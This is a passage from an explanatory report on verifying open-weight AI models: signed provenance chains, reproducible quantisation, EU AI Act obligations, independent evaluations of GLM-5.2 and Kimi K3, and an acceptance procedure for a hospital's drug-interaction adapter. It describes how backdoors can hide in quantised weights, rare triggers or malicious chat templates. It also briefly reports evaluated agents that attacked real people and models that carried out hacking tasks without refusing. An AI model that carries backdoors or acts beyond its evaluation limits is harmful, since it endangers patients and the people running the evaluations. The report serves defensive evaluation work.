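The generator supplies the required structure, which consists of items such as a serial number and the version of the format. Every model therefore starts with 20 points, even if its publisher has documented nothing. The 40 percent for purpose and supplier arises similarly, because the generator filled in two of the five fields for practically every model and almost never the other three. A score of 54 is therefore less impressive than it looks, and a law or contract that required only a valid CycloneDX file would achieve very little.

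A bill of materials can also describe a program that uses models. In *Demystifying the Evolution of Neural Networks with BOM Analysis*, Ren, Ye and colleagues built such lists for 55,997 public code repositories by searching the code for software libraries, network modules and calls to eight model hubs. If the base model were found to be faulty, the hospital could use lists like these to find every program that loads it. But a model's name in the code doesn't identify the exact weights, which the publisher may have changed since.

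An unsigned bill of materials is no better evidence than a model card. A signature shows who made the claims and gives that party a reason to be careful, but the claims can still be wrong.

### One chain, from dataset to 4-bit copy

Suppose everyone who helped to make the clinic's model had signed their part of the work.

| Signed link | What it establishes | What the user loses without it |
|---|---|---|
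| The curator signs the hashes of the web text | The curator released exactly these files | Any sign that someone altered the text before training |
| The company attests that it trained the base model on that text | Which data produced the base model | Any firm connection between the base model and its data |
| The hospital group attests that it fine-tuned that base model on certain textbooks | The medical model's parent and added data | Proof of which licence terms and known faults apply |
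| A volunteer attests that the 4-bit copy came from the medical model | Which weights the volunteer claims to have used | Any connection between the clinic's file and the earlier records |

Each attestation is still only a claim by its signer, unless trusted hardware backs it up or somebody repeats the step.

If one attestation is missing, the chain breaks at that point. Without the company's attestation, the clinic can trace its copy back to the base model but no further. The curator has signed a dataset, but the clinic can't tell whether that dataset has anything to do with the model. If the hospital group's attestation is missing, the clinic can compare weights to see whether the medical model is related to the base model, but it won't learn which textbooks the group used.

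The volunteer's link is the most likely to be weak. Liu and Tsai point out that developers sign the full-precision weights, not the quantised copy that many people run. The volunteer can sign the copy, but that signature shows only who made the copy, and a volunteer who had planted a backdoor could produce an equally valid one.

A stronger check is to quantise the signed weights again and see whether the result is identical. The equivalent check works for ordinary software, and more than 96 percent of the packages in the Debian operating system give the same file when rebuilt. Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. The original weights and any calibration data (a record of which weights matter most on sample text) were available for 148 of them. But none of the 198 recorded the full software environment that produced the quantised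 copy, partly because GGUF has no field for it.

The environment matters because computers don't all round numbers at the same points in a calculation. For example, suppose a machine that keeps two significant digits computes 3.4 × 3.4 − 11. It gets 12 − 11 = 1 if it rounds after the multiplication, but 0.56 if it rounds only at the end. Differences like this can change the scale that the quantiser picks for a block of weights, and so change the file.

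Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four repositories whose publishers had disclosed their inputs. Following the model cards reproduced none of the files in a popular 4-bit format. When they added the rounding setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each matrix, seven of eight files matched perfectly on computers with Intel-type processors and five of eight on those with Arm processors. Changing one compiler setting from its default would make the output identical on all the machines they tested, but would worsen perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by 0.06 percent.

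If a rebuilt file is only nearly identical, the clinic can't rule out tampering. In Liu and Tsai's tests, changes to about 0.2 percent of the weights could go undetected among ordinary rounding differences. In the clinic's model, that would be 16 million weights. The researchers' statistical test also failed to detect a targeted change to the numbers that represent tokens. Checking a sample of the file doesn't help much either, because if an attacker had altered 10 of a million blocks, the clinic would have to check about 260,000 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding one.

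Even if a rebuilt copy matches perfectly, the original weights may still be unsafe. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare full-precision weights that become harmful only when someone quantises them, and a faithful rebuild would reproduce the harmful copy exactly. The clinic can quantise the signed medical model itself instead of depending on the volunteer. This takes far less computing than training, but the clinic still has to test the result.

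### What the EU AI Act asks for

Signatures and attestations are voluntary, but the EU AI Act makes some documentation compulsory for "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. That is about enough to train a model with a billion weights on a large dataset.

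The company or person that puts such a model on the EU market is its provider, even if the model is free. Providers have to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities, covering the model's design, training, data, computing power and energy use;
- give information about the model's abilities and limits to companies that build it into their products;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
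- publish a summary of the training data;
- appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including testing the models for safety, reporting serious incidents and protecting the models against theft. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Open-source providers don't have to keep the technical documentation, inform other companies or appoint a representative, unless their model has systemic risk. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these rules. To qualify for the exemption, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it without payment, and must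 publish the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model, including its limitations. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires very large companies to buy a separate licence, but it can include proportionate safety restrictions.

The exemption makes sense for weights and architecture, which anyone can inspect in an open model, but less sense for the training process, which users can't determine from the weights. The hospital, which downloads open models, may therefore be entitled to less information about training than a company that buys access to a closed model.

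### When a modifier becomes a provider

According to the European Commission (2025), the provider of a model on a hub is whoever uploaded it, not the hub. If several organisations develop a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it may be the group itself.

A person who modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third as much computation as training the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, including any added training data.

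The hospital group is far below the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so training the base model's 8 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would take 4.8 × 10¹⁸, or a hundred-thousandth as much. The group would have to use more than 3.3 trillion tokens to pass one-third of the original computation. If it couldn't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold would be a third of 10²³ operations, or about 690 billion tokens for this model. In that case, the threshold for a parent model with systemic risk would be a third of 10²⁵ operations.

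The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. It reasons that a change involving that much computing is likely to be significant. But changes that use little computing can also have large effects. Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning on ordinary questions sharply increased Llama 2's harmful answers, and merging models takes no training. Removing a model's refusals would also fall far below the threshold. The Commission could still argue that such a change was significant, since computing is only an indicator, but the present rule doesn't require anyone to document most of the modified models on a hub. A rule that covered every fine-tuned model, however, would impose paperwork on hundreds of thousands of hobbyists and researchers, many of whom would probably ignore it.

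The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The hospital could have separate duties for the finished assistant, because the Act regulates AI systems as well as the models inside them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on providers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the base model of an older family may still legally lack a data summary.

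*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. After several incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems, a spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could also "withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

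The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some requests concerned security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. Incorrect or misleading replies can lead to fines, and the office can evaluate a model itself if the replies are insufficient.

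Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was reviewing the replies by 11 October, and that a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the office also asked Anthropic and OpenAI about their agents. A Commission official said that the Act doesn't apply while a model is being tested, but does if the model gets out and affects the EU market. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on sale.

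These requests suggest that the Commission takes missing data summaries seriously. The threat of a fine also gives large providers a reason to tell the truth. But providers write their own summaries, and the technical documentation goes to the authorities rather than the public. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a channel for companies that build on other people's models. The hospital could complain there if the maker of a closed model refused to describe the model's limits. It would have no such claim against the volunteer who made the German model, because the volunteer almost certainly isn't a provider.

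## What tests must a component pass, and who should run them?

A signed, well-documented adapter can still give bad medical advice, so someone has to test its behavior before others rely on it. A component for a shared library needs testing alone, in combination with other components, and after every change. The publisher can run many of these tests, but independent testers should repeat the most important ones with questions the publisher has never seen. Even with many questions, testers can only estimate an upper limit on how often the component fails on questions of the same kind.

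### What 3,000 good answers show

Suppose a small firm offers the hospital an adapter for drug interactions. Testers ask it n questions and find no dangerous answers. Let p be the share of all such questions that it would answer dangerously. If the questions are independent, the chance of n good answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians usually look for the p that would give a clean run only 5 percent of the time:

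(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 3,000 good answers with no failures, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. After 30, the limit is 10 percent. If one of the 3,000 answers is dangerous, the limit rises to about 0.16 percent.

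"95 percent confidence" means that an adapter with a failure rate of 0.1 percent or more would pass at most one time in 20. But if the firm submitted 20 different versions, each with a failure rate of 0.1 percent, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one passed. The library should therefore count the attempts and require a longer test after each failure.

The limit also depends on the questions and on the people who mark the answers. If the testers reworded 100 questions to make 3,000, the test might be little more informative than a test of 100, which would put the limit at 3 percent. If the markers notice only half of the dangerous answers, the limit doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Even at a rate of 0.1 percent, a hospital that asks 10,000 questions a month would get about ten dangerous answers a month.

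The rule is almost no help in detecting a backdoor whose trigger almost never appears in ordinary questions. An attacker could choose a nonsense word from the roughly 209 billion possible eight-letter strings. If one ordinary question in a billion contains the trigger, and the adapter fails only on those questions, the testers would be right that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. The attacker could still cause a failure at will by including the trigger in a question.

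Passing a long test barely changes the odds that such a backdoor exists. The backdoored adapter would pass the 3,000-question test 99.9997 percent of the time, almost as often as a perfect adapter, which would always pass. If the hospital put the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 10 before the test, it should still do so afterwards. It would have to ask about 3 billion questions to have a 95 percent chance of hitting the trigger by accident.

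### What other users need to know about a test

Few hospitals can mark thousands of answers for every candidate model, so hospitals would like to use other people's test results. They can do so only if they know exactly what the testers ran and how.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much detail a test report needs. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that evaluates AI models, and covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. It chose the 8-bit version over the 16-bit one because Z.ai seemed to use the 8-bit version for its own customers. The report describes the settings, the agent software and the limit on how much text the model could process per task. However, it doesn't give a hash of the weights, so a hospital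 using the model couldn't prove that it had the files CAISI tested.

Small differences in a test's set-up can change the results. In the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without that prompt, so a tester who left it out might have accused Z.ai of exaggerating its scores.

Even the same office can get different scores for the same model. The July report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A later assessment by CAISI and its British counterpart gives 24 percent. The difference is almost three times the standard error in the first report, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Different settings seem a more likely cause, but neither document explains the difference.

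Testers also need questions that publishers can't train on. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* compares ordinary benchmarks to take-home tests, on which it is fairly easy to cheat. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that sells evaluations, says that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests and that a trustworthy test must use private data. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is sound. However, outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes. An examiner can reduce this problem by publishing a few questions at the start and the rest when it retires them.

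A test result also expires when the adapter, base model, router, chat template or numerical precision changes.

### How publishers' scores compare with independent ones

CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's own tests, one of graduate-level science and one of mathematics, to check that it had set up the model correctly. It reproduced Z.ai's results on both. Publishers' scores can therefore be accurate for the tests they choose to report.

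CAISI's tests gave less support to Z.ai's broader claim, which placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. The table combines results from this report and CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. SWE-Bench Verified is a public test of fixing faults in real software.

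| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

The models rank differently on the public test and on PortBench, the private one. GLM-5.2 is 4 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public test and 18 points behind on PortBench. This could mean that its developers trained it on material close to the public questions, but the scores don't prove it. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same pair of scores, so PortBench may just be better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

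According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, DeepSeek also presented its model as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI judged it closer to the older GPT-5. The Decoder adds that CAISI probably has a political agenda of its own. CAISI's figures show the gap between American and Chinese models widening, while an index from the independent company Artificial Analysis shows it staying about the same.

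Publishers may mislead users more by what they leave out than by the scores they report. Z.ai published no results on hacking ability, resistance to attackers who try to take over an agent, or refusals, but CAISI tested all three. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop an attack step by step. None of 31 publicly known attacks took over the model, but that result alone would have made it look safer than it was. When CAISI then used a program that searches for attacks suited to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

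These are two large developers with reputations to protect, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of scores from thousands of individual uploaders, whom nobody has audited in the same way.

### The British and American test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI to test Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking but is a useful example of what public evaluators can do and how they report their limits.

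The institutes used ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks, and a simulated company network of about 20 computers. An attack on the network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench it scored 32 percent, but it never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses. The leading models did that in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any part of either test.

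The samples are small. By the rule of three, no successes in 41 tasks is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 7 percent on similar tasks. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a rate from 0.3 to 45 percent. The institutes also note that the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had deliberately left open. A real company would usually be harder to attack. The institutes switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so the comparison doesn't apply to the public versions.

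The institutes ran only a selection of tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They first published the results on 23 July, and Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July. Anyone who downloaded the model later couldn't assume the files matched the model the institutes had tested.

Critics question whether CAISI, the American office, is independent. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, its parent agency, NIST, quoted the commerce secretary as saying it was clear "that American AI dominates". This gives readers reason for suspicion, although CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers. For example, it found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Suspicion is harder to settle when tests are private, because outsiders can't repeat them.

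The office has since stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has no permanent leader. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two unnamed former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* describes NIST's appeal for companies to host open-weight models for the office's tests, since running even a free model requires expensive computers.

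UK AISI has more money, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. Once a developer has published the weights, the institute doesn't need permission. Neither office is likely to test a drug-interaction adapter, because both concentrate on risks to national security and public safety. The hospital can copy their methods but will have to get test results elsewhere.

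### An acceptance procedure for one medical adapter

Suppose a shared library holds 100 experts built on the same base model, and the small firm submits its drug-interaction adapter. The library could use the following procedure.

| Step | What the library does | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Opens the files on a machine with no internet connection or patient records | Programs that run on loading, unexpected scripts | Faults in the weights, malware that waits |
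| Origin | Checks the signature, base model, licence and training records | Imitations, altered files, licence conflicts | A genuine publisher with bad data or bad intentions |
| Behaviour alone | Asks private questions about medicine and other subjects | Frequent errors, weakened refusals | Rare errors, most backdoors |
| Behaviour in combination | Repeats the tests with other experts attached | Faults that appear in many combinations | A fault planted in one untested combination |
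| Limited release | Lets one ward use the adapter while a pharmacist checks every answer | Trouble with real wording and working habits | Rare errors, unusual patients |
| Monitoring | Records versions and router choices, and reviews a sample of answers | A frequent new fault | Isolated bad answers outside the sample |
| Withdrawal | Blocks the version and warns its users | Further use by connected systems | Private copies, merged models that contain it |

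Isolated tests need strict rules about internet access, especially for agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest hacking tests after agents took action against real people during an evaluation. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI then tightened internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. The library can use the same isolated machine for the behaviour tests.

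The origin check should produce a permanent record of the exact files, their hashes, the exact version of the base model, and any other models that generated training data.

To test the adapter's behaviour alone, pharmacists write 3,000 private questions, and the library sets the pass mark before anyone sees the answers. If the library allowed no dangerous answers, it would reject many good adapters. An adapter with a true failure rate of 0.02 percent, a fifth of the 0.1 percent limit, would fail the test 45 percent of the time. If the library asked about 4,750 questions and allowed one dangerous answer, it could still claim a failure rate below 0.1 percent, and the same adapter would fail the test only 25 percent of the time. At a minute per answer, the pharmacists' marking would take 79 hours instead of 50.

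The library should add a few hundred harmful requests, harmless questions that sound dangerous, and ordinary questions from outside medicine. Comparing the answers with the base model's would show what the adapter changed. A backdoor detector could give some protection against an attacker who hadn't prepared for it.

The new adapter forms 100 new pairs with the experts already in the library. Asking each pair 300 questions would be enough to show that a pair with no failures in the test fails less than 1 percent of the time, but it would produce 30,000 answers to mark. Pharmacists can't read that many, so a program would have to mark most of them while people check a sample.

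Groups of three are harder to cover, because the adapter creates 4,950 new ones. If the library tested 300 of these at random and found no bad groups, the rule of three would show that fewer than 1 percent are bad, which still allows almost 50 bad groups. An attacker needs only one, and the sample has about a 6 percent chance of including any particular group. Sampling therefore can't replace a router that refuses untested combinations, even though such a router makes the library less flexible.

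During limited release, the ward might ask 50 questions a day, or 1,500 in 30 days. If the pharmacist finds no dangerous answers, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers is 0.2 percent, a weaker result than the laboratory test gave. But the ward's questions come from real work, with abbreviations, spelling mistakes and missing details that the writers of the laboratory questions may not have thought of. The pharmacist must see each answer before a doctor acts on it.

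When the whole hospital uses the adapter, nobody can check every answer. If it gives 10,000 answers a month and staff review 200 at random, a new fault that affects 1 percent of answers has an 87 percent chance of appearing in the first month's sample, but one that affects 0.1 percent has only an 18 percent chance. Doctors also need an easy way to report a bad answer, because they may notice a fault that the sample misses.

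Before anything goes wrong, the library should decide who can withdraw an adapter. The hospital's software could check a list of withdrawn versions every morning, refuse to load them, and return to the last combination that passed. Withdrawal is much less effective outside the library. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, and that replacing it can take months. The report has a strong political slant, but the same problem applies to models from any country.

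### What software libraries have learned

Software projects have long had to choose whether to check contributions before or after publication. In Debian, a free operating system, volunteer maintainers prepare each package, and a small team reviews new packages before accepting them, mainly for licensing and compliance with Debian's rules. A stable version appears about every two years and then changes little apart from fixes. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, and npm, the main one for JavaScript, let people publish immediately, and staff and outside researchers look for malicious packages afterwards.

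Debian's review doesn't catch everything. In 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor into two releases of xz Utils, after spending more than two years earning the project's trust. Both releases reached Debian's development versions. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor about five weeks after the first of these releases, while investigating why some logins had become half a second slower. The delay before a stable release protected most users, because the backdoor never reached Debian's stable version.

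Open registries can remove a bad package faster, but they also distribute it faster. In September 2025, an attacker took over a developer's npm account and published malicious versions of several very popular packages, which were available for about two hours. Model hubs have sometimes taken much longer to remove bad files. Two of the malicious chat models that Malspark found on Hugging Face stayed there for about two weeks, and the damaged pickle files apparently stayed for more than eight months. A library that accepted only versions at least 30 days old would have avoided the npm attack and the chat models, but not the pickle files.

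Reviewing a whole model hub would take far more work than reviewing a library. Hugging Face grew by about 77,000 models a month between November 2023 and September 2026. Reviewing the new models at only ten hours each would take about 4,800 full-time staff. Reviewing a library of 100 experts, at 80 hours of marking each, would take about four people working for a year.

Curators can introduce faults too. In 2006, a Debian maintainer's change to the encryption software OpenSSL made its secret keys easy to guess, and nobody noticed for almost two years. If a library quantises or merges the experts it accepts, someone else should test the results.

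### Who has the duty to check

Publishers know what went into a model, and they can test it before anyone depends on it. A company that sells a medical adapter has little excuse for skipping the tests. But a volunteer who gives away a German adapter has no budget to run a 3,000-question test, and a legal duty to run one might stop volunteers from sharing. European law currently imposes no such duty on most people who modify models.

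Platforms see every upload and can protect all their users at once, but they don't always accept responsibility for a problem. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) reports that Fogel's security company told Hugging Face in June 2025 that its website could display a harmless chat template while another file in the same repository contained a malicious one. A week later, Hugging Face replied that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability, and that it would make no immediate changes. LM Studio, a program for running models at home, replied that users were responsible for reviewing models and downloading trusted ones.

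Both replies are partly reasonable. A platform can't judge whether every unusual template suits its purpose, and a program that opens files can't investigate their authors. But users can't review a template they don't see, and Hugging Face controls what its pages display. Attackers used malicious templates on the site in November 2026.

Only the hospital knows its patients, its abbreviations and what its doctors will do with an answer, so it must do some of the testing itself. But having every hospital repeat the same general tests would be wasteful. If 200 hospitals each spent 79 hours marking answers, the total would be almost 16,000 hours. If an outside auditor did the marking once and each hospital spent five hours on local questions, the total would be about 1,100 hours.

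Auditors need protection from the developers they evaluate. According to the Associated Press, large AI companies can limit the access of outside evaluators or stop using them. A library could avoid this by collecting fees from its users and choosing the auditor itself. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that large developers be legally allowed to cooperate on security, without breaking competition law, if they regularly release open-weight models that have passed independent risk evaluations. This would give a library better-tested base models, but the library would still have to test the adapters.

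Open weights make independent testing easier. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face and other organisations argued in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) that many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, while a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signatories, which later included OpenAI. Many of them profit from open models, but CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 supports their point, because CAISI could run the model on its own servers without Z.ai's help. A downloaded model also stays the same after testing, whereas a company can change an online model at any time.

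The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. UK AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Permission to inspect a model also doesn't mean that anyone will. Most researchers will choose a famous model over an adapter with 40 downloads, so a library has to arrange for the less popular components to be inspected.

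The platform's owner also matters, because Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face would put a chip supplier in charge of the site where its rivals publish. According to Business Standard, Nvidia says its engineers could improve the Hub's safety and model evaluation, which is plausible given its resources. The Indian Express (2026) reports a worry that Nvidia could still make models on the site run fastest on its own chips, despite its promise to support other makers' hardware. A similar conflict of interest could affect safety, because the owner would decide how prominently to display warnings about its own models and competitors' models.

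Nvidia is also helping to write the tests. On 1 December 2026 it released Model Risk Bench, a free set of risk definitions, evaluations and training methods developed with partners including Microsoft and Hugging Face. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis has built the risk definitions into its safety index, which tests how models respond to harmful and legitimate requests. A shared public test gives small publishers a useful minimum standard, but they can train their models to pass it. A library should therefore have a separate body keep its private medical questions, choose which experts to test and publish the results without asking the hub's owner, since that body could download the weights like any other user.
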